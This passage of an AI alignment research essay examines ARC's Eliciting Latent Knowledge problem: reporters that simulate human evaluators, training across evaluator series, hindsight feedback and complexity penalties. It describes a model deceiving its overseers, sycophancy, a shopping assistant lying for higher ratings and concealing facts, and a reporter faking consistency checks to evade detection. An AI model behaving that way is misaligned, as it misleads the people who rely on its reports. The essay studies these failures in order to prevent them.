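for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, we would trust the group's estimate of X even after learning what the predictor believes.

Suppose we learn that the group puts the chance that the diamond is on its pedestal at 95 percent, while a reasonable interpretation of the predictor's state gives 2 percent. If the group dominates the predictor, we would still put the chance at about 95 percent. If we would move toward 2 percent, we think the predictor's state contains information that the group lacks, so the group doesn't dominate it. Christiano requires dominance to hold for every reasonable way of interpreting a computation as having beliefs, and admits that he can't say exactly what "reasonable" covers. Armstrong objected that beliefs are as hard to infer from behavior as preferences are,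 so the people doing the interpreting would have to supply some of the beliefs themselves.

If a plan included a secret way into the vault's computer, and the predictor knew that it would work, a universal group would know too. A reporter could therefore simulate the group without doing harm. Because the definition of universality depends on our own expectations, it can't rule out a plan that fools the group by luck. A search through many plans might find one, so Christiano would apply the condition to the whole search as well as to each plan.

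To become universal, the group has to connect the predictor's concepts to its own. In one of Christiano's examples, a model simulates a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, atom by atom. The group has to find out which atoms make up Alice before it can learn anything about her from the simulation. It could search for a hypothesis that links the atoms to people, and would have reason to trust one that explained many familiar facts at once. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than the one that found the model.

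He is more worried about computations that work without any reason people can follow. He doubts that amplification or debate would be universal in practice without some further mechanism, even when the debaters train alongside the model and share its weights and activations.

The group also has to establish that its reading is correct. One debater might say that a number in the predictor's state tracks the diamond, while its opponent says that the number tracks whether the camera will show a diamond. The judge can settle this for the software flaw with a case that a trusted operator planned and labeled, but there is no such case for the alien regularity. The group would instead need a general description of a correct translation. Finding one is the problem ELK started with, and ARC is still looking. ARC also wants to be convinced that a debate or a tree of assistants could apply that description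 with enough time.

The table shows which attacks the group catches under three assumptions about its assistants, provided that the group reasons well enough to use what it has and the predictor represents each theft correctly.

| Attack | See only the video and actions | Also read the state, checked only on cases people can label | Also read the state, known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Caught | Caught | Caught |
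| Software flaw | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Memory attack | Caught only if the group learns the physics | Caught if the group learns the physics or the reading happens to be right | Caught |
| Alien regularity | Missed | Caught only if the reading happens to be right | Caught |

A reporter that simulates the group gives the same answers as the group. Under the last assumption, it would be right about all four attacks. But an owner who had a reading known to be correct could use that reading as the direct translator and wouldn't need to train a reporter on the group's labels.

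## Training on weaker evaluators and asking for a stronger one

An owner without such a reading can still hire evaluators of different quality, from a labeler with ten minutes to a team that has spent months on the relevant physics. Better evaluators catch thefts that weaker ones miss. Several entries in ARC's 2022 contest proposed teaching a model this progression, in the hope that the model would extrapolate beyond the best evaluator anyone can hire.

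The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth evaluator in the series. Later evaluators might be people who judge more carefully, have done more science, or have more help from AI. The judgments of H(n) should become correct once n is large enough. Trainers collect labels from H(1) up to H(N), the best evaluator available to them. They hope the trained model will report the truth, or at least what H(K) would say for some K much larger than N.

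### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

ARC likens the idea to "Turning reflection up to 11", an earlier proposal by Christiano. Evans's 2017 workshop slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, list that proposal as related to predicting what someone would conclude after reasoning at length, running experiments or consulting experts.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected a real series of this kind. Volunteers gave the probability that, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to answer, 60 more to revise, and another 180 to revise again. In a second task, they judged statements about US politics, with longer time limits and a search engine. Algorithms then had to predict each person's slowest answer. In the hardest version, the training data included the slowest answer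 for only 3 percent of person-question pairs.

On the estimation questions, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098 when it could train on all the slow answers and 0.112 in the hardest version, compared with 0.138 for guessing 50 percent every time. Fast answers therefore helped somewhat in predicting slow ones. But Evans and colleagues say that their dataset has serious limitations, partly because people's fast and slow answers were too similar, which left little progression to learn. Ought, which ran the study with Oxford researchers, relates the task on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, to predicting the judgments of people with increasing amounts of AI help.

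Evans and colleagues also scored a "clairvoyant" that always gave the correct answer with full confidence. Its error was 0.216, much worse than guessing 50 percent, because people were often unsure or wrong. A second clairvoyant, which used the correct answer only to predict what people typically say, had an error of 0.111. This scoring suited the study's goal of predicting people. But when trainers reward a reporter for matching its evaluators, knowing the truth helps the reporter only by helping it predict what those evaluators will say.

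### Three evaluators and an attack they all miss

Suppose the vault's owner has three evaluators. H(1) watches the video and thinks of a few software flaws. H(2) checks all hundred flaws. H(3) does the same and has also learned the physics of the camera's memory. The table shows what each would typically conclude about the four test attacks.

| Attack | H(1) | H(2) | H(3) | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
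| Screen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Software flaw | Safe | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Memory attack | Safe | Safe | Stolen | Stolen |
| Alien regularity | Safe | Safe | Safe | Stolen |

First, suppose the trainers ask each evaluator only about plans the evaluator can follow, and pool the labels without recording who wrote them. Every label is then correct. The direct translator matches them all, but so do reporters that simulate H(3) or H(4), where H(4) is a person who has taken one more physics course than anyone the owner could hire.

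ARC's first counterexample is that the reporter may learn to simulate H(M) for some M greater than N, which makes it a better judge than any evaluator it was trained on. But if simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than running the translator, nothing in the training favors the translator. If H(M) still doesn't understand the alien regularity, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Even if the series eventually reaches an evaluator H(K) who would recognize the alien regularity, nothing makes training continue as far as K. And if each evaluator has more time than the last but no new science, the series never reaches such an evaluator. It approaches perfect inference in the human Bayes net, which misses even the memory attack.

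The trainers can rule out a reporter that simulates a single H(M) by keeping the evaluators' mistakes in the labels. Suppose each evaluator labels 100 plans of each type, and the trainers attach the evaluator's number, n, to each label. Of the 1,200 labels, 600 are wrong. A reporter that always gives H(3)'s verdict contradicts 300 labels, 200 from H(1) and 100 from H(2). One that always gives the honest answer contradicts all 600 wrong labels, so a reporter has to use n to match every label.

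The trainers hope the reporter will work out what really happened and then leave out whatever evaluator n would miss. The number of missed attacks falls from three to two to one, so at n = 4 the reporter should have nothing to leave out and would answer "stolen" for the alien regularity.

ARC's second counterexample is a reporter that treats n as information about where a label came from. For each plan and n, it predicts what the person who wrote the label would have written. Its predictions also match all 1,200 labels. But there is no fourth evaluator, so the reporter has to interpret an n of 4 some other way, perhaps as a mistyped 3.

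Larger numbers make this worse. Suppose n is the number of hours an evaluator spent on a plan, and the owner asks for the verdict at n = 10,000,000, which is about 1,100 years and longer than anyone has ever thought about a plan. If a typing error would produce that number once in 100,000 labels and a real evaluator would produce it once in a billion, the typing error is 10,000 times as likely. The reporter then predicts "safe", the label given by an ordinary evaluator who mistyped the hours.

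A person shown the table would probably continue the pattern correctly, and a trained model might too. But ARC objects that the labels also fit incorrect continuations. The trainers can't add a label that rules these out, because they would need someone who recognizes the alien regularity as a theft.

### Describing the evaluator in words

Harris and colleagues tested a version of the proposal in August 2026. Their method, Evaluation-Conditioned Training, replaces the number n with a description of the evaluator at the start of each training prompt. After training, users instead describe a better evaluator than any in the training data.

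For the vault, the description could be "an evaluator who knows whether the diamond is on its pedestal". The method is attractive because the owner can write this without knowing where the diamond is. Harris and colleagues argue more generally that accurately describing how we give feedback is easier than giving feedback that accurately reflects what we want.

Harris and colleagues expect ordinary training to correct some mistakes even without a description of the evaluator. In experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors but not all. Systematic errors are harder to avoid because copying them reduces the training loss. Harris and colleagues want the model to associate those errors with the description of the flawed evaluator, so that the errors disappear when the description changes.

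The first experiment was an attempt to get even-handed political writing from a model trained only on slanted answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these answers from four editorial perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Under a progressive label, it wrote a strong answer for the progressive side of an issue and a weak one for the conservative side, and it did the reverse under a conservative label.

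Harris and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,300 prompts. One group saw the correct label with each answer, and another saw no labels. A third saw shuffled labels, to check whether extra text in the prompt had any effect of its own. At test time, the label was "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 then compared the models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue.

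The second experiment concerned sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. A model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, and half the time the user had not. The reward depended on a "suggestibility" score s:

| User's sum | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
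| Wrong | s | 1 |

Harris and colleagues expressed s in the prompt as a percentage of its maximum, 1.5. They trained on values from 0.5 to 1.5, or 33 to 100 percent. For the main test, they set the percentage in the prompt to 0, which describes an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement.

| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
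| False agreement | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels clearly beat both controls. The political models trained with them also refused fewer requests, 0.5 percent compared with 3.8 percent for the models without labels. But the gains on sums were unreliable. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original tendency to agree. The average and spread across runs suggest that false agreement was around 10 percent in the six successful runs and above 40 percent in the other three.

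In the political experiment, the untuned model had no slanted training and scored 82.0 percent when given the same request to be unbiased. It wrote more even-handedly than any of the other models, although it refused 8.7 percent of the time. Slanted training without labels lowered the score by 32 percentage points, and correct labels prevented about half of that drop. Labels are therefore useful if the only available data are slanted, which was the question Harris and colleagues wanted to answer. But the model could already write even-handedly, so the experiment doesn't show that labels can extend its abilities. Harris and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough guide because the grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers.

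"Unbiased" also lies between the perspectives in the training data, halfway from moderately progressive to moderately conservative. H(4) doesn't lie between H(1) and H(3).

The sums come closer to extending a series, since 0 percent is outside the training range. But half of the training scores were below 1, and at those scores the model already earned more reward for correcting a wrong sum than for agreeing with it. It only had to learn that honesty earns more than agreement at lower percentages, then apply that to an even lower one. Without labels, the average score was 1, so agreeing with a wrong sum and correcting it earned the same reward on average. That may be why the unlabeled models ended up about where they started.

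Harris and colleagues also used a test at s = 0.25, a score outside the training range, to help choose which saved version of each model to keep. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but the vault's owner couldn't do it, because testing a reporter on H(4)'s verdicts requires knowing some of them.

Neither experiment included observations that mislead every evaluator. The model could check each sum from the prompt, and some of the training rewards favored the right answer. A closer analogue of the alien regularity would be a mistake that earns reward under every training label. For example, trainers could reward the model for accepting 7 + 8 = 16 at every score from 33 to 100 percent, then test whether it corrects the sum at 0 percent.

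In an appendix, Harris and colleagues discuss an objection close to ARC's second counterexample. A model might use the label only to identify which real evaluation procedure produced the feedback, and then ignore a label that describes a hypothetical one. They reply that the model will probably take the label at face value to some extent, because even a label that only makes it more confident about one feature of the evaluation is informative. They remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more attention.

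The reply supports their claim that the method improves on ordinary training, but ARC needs the model to treat the label as accurate in the one case where every real evaluator would be wrong. No set of rewards can guarantee this, since Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback on an agent's behavior can't guarantee honesty.

### Judging a decision after its consequences

Sometimes the owner can get a better evaluator by waiting. A customer who has had a television for a week knows things about it that she didn't know in the shop. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training shopping assistants. It uses a model to simulate what happens after the purchase instead of waiting for it to happen.

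In the main setting, a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. The customer gets a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

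Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, and U(s, z) is the utility she can expect if she acts on z in that world. In the foresight value, s comes from her beliefs b, which the chatbot can influence. In the hindsight value, s comes from a world model whose internal state w doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. She still buys whatever the chatbot persuaded her to buy, but her beliefs no longer determine how the purchase turns out.

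Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, she buys nothing, and both values are 0. If it claims that the cheapest one does, and she is 95 percent sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. The lie therefore earns more reward than the truth when the chatbot is trained on her immediate satisfaction, and less when it is trained on hindsight.

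A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops had served the customer better. Its choices matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked. In one set of runs, an assistant trained on immediate feedback got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. When the assistant was trained on hindsight feedback, given after the outcomes were simulated, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

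Two hundred people then each went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two trained assistants. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after those who had bought something learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
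| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so an evaluator who relied on them alone couldn't have told which assistant was misleading people. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct a systematic error in human feedback when the outcome exposes it.

The method works less well when the outcome reveals only some of the relevant facts. In one simulated case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, both had them, but the assistant, which had been trained with hindsight, said that only option A did. The customer bought option A, and it met her requirement. In this version of the training, she learned how her purchase turned out but nothing about the other products, so she never found out that she had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial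 hindsight, which can still reward an assistant for concealing information.

### When the camera keeps showing a diamond

The vault's owner could detect some thefts in hindsight. If the robber's screen rips an hour later, or the owner visits the vault the next morning and finds an empty pedestal, an evaluator can correct the label. A reporter that simulated the original labeler would then contradict the corrected labels. Evaluators with increasing hindsight form a natural series, in which H(1) judges after a minute, H(2) after a day and H(3) after a year.

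Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who sees all the consequences. After N further steps, the possible error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound falls from 18 with no hindsight to about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. But the theorem compares outcomes as the evaluator observes them. If a corrupted camera shows the diamond on its pedestal for all 50 steps, the evaluator only becomes more confident that the plan worked.

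If the tampering lasts and nobody can inspect the room, H(1), H(2) and H(3) all give the same false answer, and extending the series to a century doesn't change that answer.

The naive human simulator already has considerable hindsight, since it works from the predicted video of everything that happens after the actions. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center rejected a proposal to reward reporters whose answers help a person predict later video. If the diamond is gone but the camera keeps showing it, the reward would favor the false answer, because a person told that the diamond is safe will predict the video correctly, while a person told the truth may expect to see an empty pedestal.

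Simulating the consequences instead of waiting for them introduces another source of error. Liang and colleagues can tolerate an inaccurate world model because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. Their simulation can leave out the chatbot's words, which don't affect whether a television has 8K resolution. But the diamond owner's simulation has to include the plan, because the plan determines what happens to the diamond. A search over plans can therefore find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator is right about 999 plans out of 1,000, but for the last one it shows a perfectly secure vault when the diamond has been stolen. If it shows some small risk for each of the other plans, the search will pick the one that ends in theft.

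## Whether the better-informed simulators cost more than honest translation

None of the evaluators discussed so far can supply labels that only the direct translator would match. But a reporter that simulates one of them has to contain and run a model of that evaluator. If this always took more parameters or more computing time than translation, trainers could avoid every simulator by penalizing size and computing time.

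### Penalties on size and time

Christiano and colleagues would add a penalty to the training loss:

total = loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty could be the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which roughly measures its size, or the time it takes to answer. With error-free labels, training then favors whichever reporter has the lower penalty, even if λ is small.

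At first sight, the translator is simpler than the simulator. It works like a dictionary in which each entry contains instructions for finding one human concept in the predictor's state. The simulator needs the concepts, the links between them and a way to do inference. Trainers can widen the gap by training a reporter for only one question, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The translator then needs a single entry, while the simulator still needs most of its model of the human, because almost anything a person knows might affect whether she trusts the video.

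Each improvement to the simulated judge adds to the simulator's cost:

| Simulated judge | Added size | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Thought for longer | Almost none | More explanations to check |
| Learned more science | The new physics | Inference over more variables |
| Has AI assistants | What the assistants know and how the group combines it | More sub-questions to settle |

Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's depends on the predictor, which can keep growing. For example, a reporter might have to translate a predictor's low-level physical model of a room into the number of people in it. If the predictor models rigid objects, the definition of "person" may be short. The definition gets longer if the predictor models molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields. They grant that this example is unrealistic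 and that physics has a limited number of levels, but they expect other mismatches between the predictor's model and the human's to have the same effect. They find it plausible that translation is quite complex even for existing neural networks.

The Alignment Research Center's contest rules therefore tell entrants to assume that the predictor's model can be larger than the human's by any factor, even when the human has learned everything that AI assistants could teach within the budget. This assumption is less obvious for such a human than for an ordinary labeler, because the budget for lessons may grow with the predictor. Suppose the translator takes 5 million bits to describe and the science-educated judge takes 50 million. A predictor 100 times as large might need a translator of 500 million bits. If the judge's model also grows by a factor of 100, the translator is still ten times smaller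 than the judge's model. If the judge's model grows only with the square root of the predictor's size, it also reaches 500 million bits, and any further growth favors the simulator.

The second case is more likely if lessons take up a shrinking share of the training cost, as ARC would like. If the owner spent a fixed share on lessons instead, the judge would make fewer mistakes and training would be less likely to produce a simulator of that judge.

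### Reusing the predictor's work

A time penalty may favor the translator more. The predictor has already done inference in its own Bayes net, so the translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to do fresh inference in the human's Bayes net. The more work the predictor does, the more the translator can reuse. A reader of the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement asked whether this would also make the translator smaller. It should, somewhat, because the translator doesn't need its own inference procedure, but it still needs the dictionary, which is the part that grows.

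Reading off the results can also be slow. In a net with 10 trillion variables, the answer to a simple question might depend on a large share of them, but the simulator may be fast if the training questions need only simple inference. Adding very hard questions may not help, because those that are too hard for the simulator, such as decoding an encrypted message, may also be too hard for the predictor. Still, Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less conclusive than their earlier ones, because somebody might find a set of questions that slows the simulator but not the translator.

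They also consider a penalty that includes the time the predictor took to compute the parts of its state that the reporter chooses to read. Suppose the predictor works through 100 moments in order. A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at moment 40, and the screen rips at moment 90. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the first 40 moments. The simulator needs the predictor to reach moment 90, because the judge's verdict depends on the rip.

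But a more careful robber could disable the camera permanently at moment 10, then take the diamond at moment 40 only if nobody will ever find out. After ten moments, the simulator can work out that the judge will see nothing wrong and answer "yes", while the translator still has to find out whether the theft happens. Fewer tricks like this work on a better-informed judge, but any trick that judge would miss still lets the simulator finish first. The reporter can learn this shortcut in training if it saves time on even a few training cases.

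### Cells and objects

To make this comparison precise, Christiano and colleagues use John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has learned these rules. It discards possible histories of the whole grid that don't fit the observations and assigns probabilities to the rest.

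People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 square, and they explain these counts in terms of objects. An "A" is a still object of size 4. A "D" is an object of size 5 that moves diagonally, and its cells form a pattern called a glider. When two objects collide, they become an "Active" region that grows and shrinks at random. At each step, this region has a 5 percent chance of becoming an A, a 10 percent chance of becoming some unclassified "Stable" object, and a 2 percent chance of emitting a D.

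The reporter's job is to give the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Here is a simplified version of both reporters:

```
translator(histories, question):
    pattern = cells_that_make(question.object)
    answer = 0
    for each history, with probability p:
        if pattern is at question.place at question.time:
            answer = answer + p
    return answer

simulator(histories, question):
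    answer = 0
    for each history, with probability p:
        counts = what_people_see(history)
        for each story, with probability q, in human_inference(counts):
            if question.object is at question.place at question.time:
                answer = answer + p * q
    return answer
```

Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to two histories, and only one of them has a D at the place in question. The translator answers 50 percent. If both histories have the same counts, the simulator can't use the difference between them, so it answers with the probability people would infer from those counts.

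The translator consists mostly of a list of cell patterns, while the simulator consists mostly of rules for how objects behave. If a D consisted of 5,000 cells, its pattern would take about 1,000 times as much space to write down, but the rule that it moves diagonally would hardly change. The translator would also take longer to answer because it has to compare every cell in the pattern. ARC assumes that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the simulator's inference time grows more slowly than the number of cells. When objects are large enough, the simulator is therefore both smaller and faster than the translator.

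### Teaching people about collisions

We can now make the people in this world better informed by teaching them what each collision produces. The five named kinds of object, A to E, can meet in 15 pairings. Suppose each pairing can happen in 100 ways, depending on position and timing, and each outcome takes 20 bits to write down. The lessons add 30,000 bits to the human model. The sizes below assume that the original rules took 400 bits and that each cell in a pattern takes one bit.

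| Cells per object | Translator | Simulator, original rules | Simulator, with collision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 bits | 400 bits | 30,400 bits |
| 1,000 | 5,000 bits | 400 bits | 30,400 bits |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 400 bits | 30,400 bits |

The original simulator is smaller than the translator when objects have more than 80 cells. But if the newly educated people label the data, this simulator no longer matches the labels. The simulator that replaces it is smaller than the translator only when objects have more than 6,080 cells. So for objects of 1,000 cells, the lessons are enough to make a size penalty favor the translator.

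This assumes that larger objects still meet in only 100 ways. If objects of 100 cells meet in 100 ways and the number of ways grows with an object's width (roughly the square root of its cell count), the simulator becomes smaller only above about 360,000 cells. If the number of ways grows in proportion to the cell count, the simulator never becomes smaller. ARC's conclusion holds only if the judge's rules grow more slowly than the patterns, which is more plausible for "moves diagonally" than for a complete guide to collisions.

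The lessons improve the judge's answers too. Suppose two Ds meet, and the count falls from 10 to 4 and stays there. Under the original rules, the result is either an A or a Stable object with four cells. If one Stable object in ten has four cells, the odds favor an A by 5 to 1, so the judge puts the chance of an A at 83 percent. A judge taught that every such meeting leaves an A is certain of it. But if the rules omit a rare meeting that leaves a different still pattern of four cells, that judge will be certain and wrong when it occurs, while the translator will be right because it compares the cells.

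Inference can also become much slower. If ten collisions could each have happened in 100 ways, a judge who considers every combination has 10²⁰ histories to compare. But if the judge can tell from the counts how each collision went before the next one happens, 1,000 checks are enough. The effect of a time penalty therefore depends on whether the training questions include long chains that the judge can't settle one step at a time.

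If people learned the rules for the cells themselves, they would also need to know which cells make up each object. A simulator of these people would therefore contain the translator's whole dictionary along with everything else, so the translator would be smaller. It would also be faster, because the simulator would have to infer cells from counts, and there are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to place five live cells in one square of the grid. The translator can use the likely arrangements that the predictor has already found. This limit is encouraging, but the competitive budget may run out long before people have been taught this much.

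### Two ways to make translation cheaper

The translator's long list of cell patterns contains information about both the predictor and the human concepts. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered crediting the translator for this by penalizing reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, but the translator outputs gibberish if the patterns change.

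But a bad reporter could memorize the predictor and give nonsense answers when attached to any other predictor. This takes few extra parameters if the predictor has a short description, as the Game of Life does. A realistic predictor also has to describe the starting state of the world, including people's psychology, and that description can't be very short. ARC doubts that this helps, because a human simulator captures the description of people just as well as the translator does.

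Some contest entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor, which is easy to translate, and making it more complex in small steps. The penalty would apply only to changes in the reporter, so an honest reporter would incur a smaller penalty by staying honest. In its contest results, the Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of representing the world. For example, a predictor that tracks gliders as whole objects might begin to track cells too, and average the two forecasts. Even if the new forecast has very little weight at first, an honest reporter needs the full list of cell patterns to interpret it. Adding a human simulator for that part could incur a smaller penalty. The resulting reporter might translate honestly what the predictor represents as gliders, but simulate a human when reporting what it represents as cells.

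### Checking whether the answers fit together

Trainers could also make simulation require more computation by checking the reporter's answers against each other. A simulator gives a plausible answer about one plan at a time, so its answers about many plans may form a strange pattern. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, in which an examiner who questions two witnesses separately can verify much more than an examiner with only one, because neither witness knows what the other was asked.

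The main example is again the robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Let X be the harmless-looking feature of repeatedly reading one memory location. For plans with X, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 percent to tampering, while people assign it 1 percent. Both assign 1 percent to a real defense, and we can treat tampering and a real defense as independent.

The diamond looks safe if either event happens. For the predictor, the probability of this is

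0.49 + 0.01 − 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.4951, or about 50 percent.

The simulator takes this probability from the predictor but uses the human model to explain why the diamond looks safe:

reported probability = P_human(explanation | looks safe, X) × P_predictor(looks safe | X).

As before, this gives 25 percent for tampering and 25 percent for a real defense. The test also requires the probability that both happened. In the human model, the diamond looks safe with probability 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, and given that it looks safe, both happened with probability 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5 percent. The simulator multiplies this by the predictor's 50 percent and reports 0.25 percent. ARC gives 0.5 percent instead, apparently because it left out this multiplication.

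If the simulator's two events were independent, both would happen about 6 percent of the time. The reported figure is far lower because, in the human model, one explanation is enough to account for a safe-looking diamond. The translator, however, reports 49 percent and 1 percent for the two events and 0.49 percent for both, which is exactly what independence implies.

To run the test, trainers ask the reporter about many plans and record whether each plan has feature X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The trainers penalize a negative correlation between tampering and safety if the diamond looks safe more often than people expect given X, and a positive correlation if it looks safe less often.

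Suppose the judge has learned some of the relevant physics and now gives plans with X a 20 percent chance of tampering. In this judge's model, the diamond looks safe with probability 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.208. The simulator reports (0.2/0.208) × 0.4951, or about 48 percent, for tampering, and (0.01/0.208) × 0.4951, or about 2 percent, for a real defense.

| Reporter | Tampering | Real defense | Both | Both, if independent | Correlation |
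|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Naive simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% | −0.32 |
| Simulator of the 20% judge | 48% | 2.4% | 0.48% | 1.1% | −0.09 |

Distinguishing the naive simulator's correlation from zero by three standard errors would take about 90 plans, while doing the same for the better-informed simulator would take about 1,200. Better judges therefore weaken this test, even though they make penalties on size and time more effective.

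The honest reporter may not have a correlation of zero, either. ARC mentions that the vault might have the resources for only one of the two responses. If the predictor represents this correctly, the translator reports probabilities of 49 percent and 1 percent for the two events and no chance of both, which gives a correlation of −0.10. A simulator of the 20 percent judge, who still treats the events as independent, has a correlation of −0.09, so the test would penalize the translator slightly more. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the simulator always implies the stronger negative correlation in cases like this. A reader of ARC's contest announcement disputed this because the simulator's correlation depends only on the human model and on how often the predictor expects the diamond to look safe. This example supports the reader's objection, since the translator has the stronger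 negative correlation.

In this example, the weaker test does little harm, because an answer of 48 percent gives the owner nearly the right warning. The worrying plans are those whose dangerous feature the judge still considers harmless. For these plans, the disagreement with the predictor is as large as before. The test could reveal it, but only after people identify the feature. They can identify repeated reading of one memory location, but they have no reason to group together the many actions behind the alien regularity.

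### Faking consistency

A bad reporter could also learn to pass the test. Christiano and colleagues describe one that starts with the human simulator's probabilities, looks for suspicious correlations that people might check, and adjusts its answers to remove them while leaving the predicted observations unchanged.

In the robber example, the naive simulator could report a 29 percent chance of tampering, a 29 percent chance of a real defense and an 8.4 percent chance of both. The diamond would still look safe about 50 percent of the time, and the correlation would be zero. But the report would understate the chance of tampering by 20 percentage points and greatly overstate the chance that the vault stopped the robber. A reporter could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the translator.

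To make the adjustment, the reporter needs to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when a plan has feature X. It could find out by running the predictor on many such plans, but that might take more computation than translation. ARC's breaker avoids this with a model of intermediate size. If the human model has size N and the predictor's model has size 10¹²N, the reporter could use a model of size 2N to find the human model's errors.

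If running a model takes time in proportion to its size, 1,000 runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N. A translator that reads only a millionth of the predictor's net takes 1,000,000N, or 500 times as long. The intermediate model doesn't need to be very accurate, because the reporter mainly needs the direction of people's error. If the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe in 50 percent of the plans with X and people estimate 2 percent, an intermediate estimate of 30 percent is enough to show that people's estimate is too low.

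The intermediate model is in effect another better-informed judge, except that nobody has to be able to understand it. Like the other better-informed judges, it can't correct errors that only the full predictor would reveal. The translator would do better on those errors if trainers can find suitable checks and give them enough weight to offset its extra cost. ARC's argument is weakest here because it depends on a model of size 2N finding most of the errors that people could check, and ARC doesn't estimate how many it would miss.

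The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. But it calls the argument that cheating takes few resources "very far from watertight". Trainers also cannot rely on recognizing a human model inside the reporter. ARC notes in its contest results that a simulator can be disguised so that nobody can easily extract or reuse that model, and still use fewer resources than the translator.

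### The missing argument

ARC concedes that the strongest simulator, which imitates the limit of AI-assisted training, may be too slow, too complex or right about everything. The first two possibilities are plausible because the improved judges use more and more resources. But a reporter only has to predict the labels, so it can use any shortcut that works on the training questions.

For example, suppose it takes 1,000 units of computation to simulate the group in full and 100 to translate, but only 10 to predict the group's labels in training. A time penalty then selects the 10-unit reporter. Showing that the full simulation takes a lot of computation doesn't help the owner unless the shortcuts also take a lot of computation on the training questions.

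The missing argument would have to show that, whatever predictor gradient descent produces, every reporter that fits the labels without translating honestly needs more computation than the translator. For this to hold, trainers need questions that the labeler can answer and whose answers the predictor has already computed, but that a simulator could answer only with a lot of computation. A software flaw chosen by a trusted operator might qualify if the predictor detects it through a pattern that the model of the human lacks, since a simulator would then need a long search to find it. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules assume that people asking questions can't find cases this hard, but leave open the possibility that the designer of a training method could find a way to generate them.

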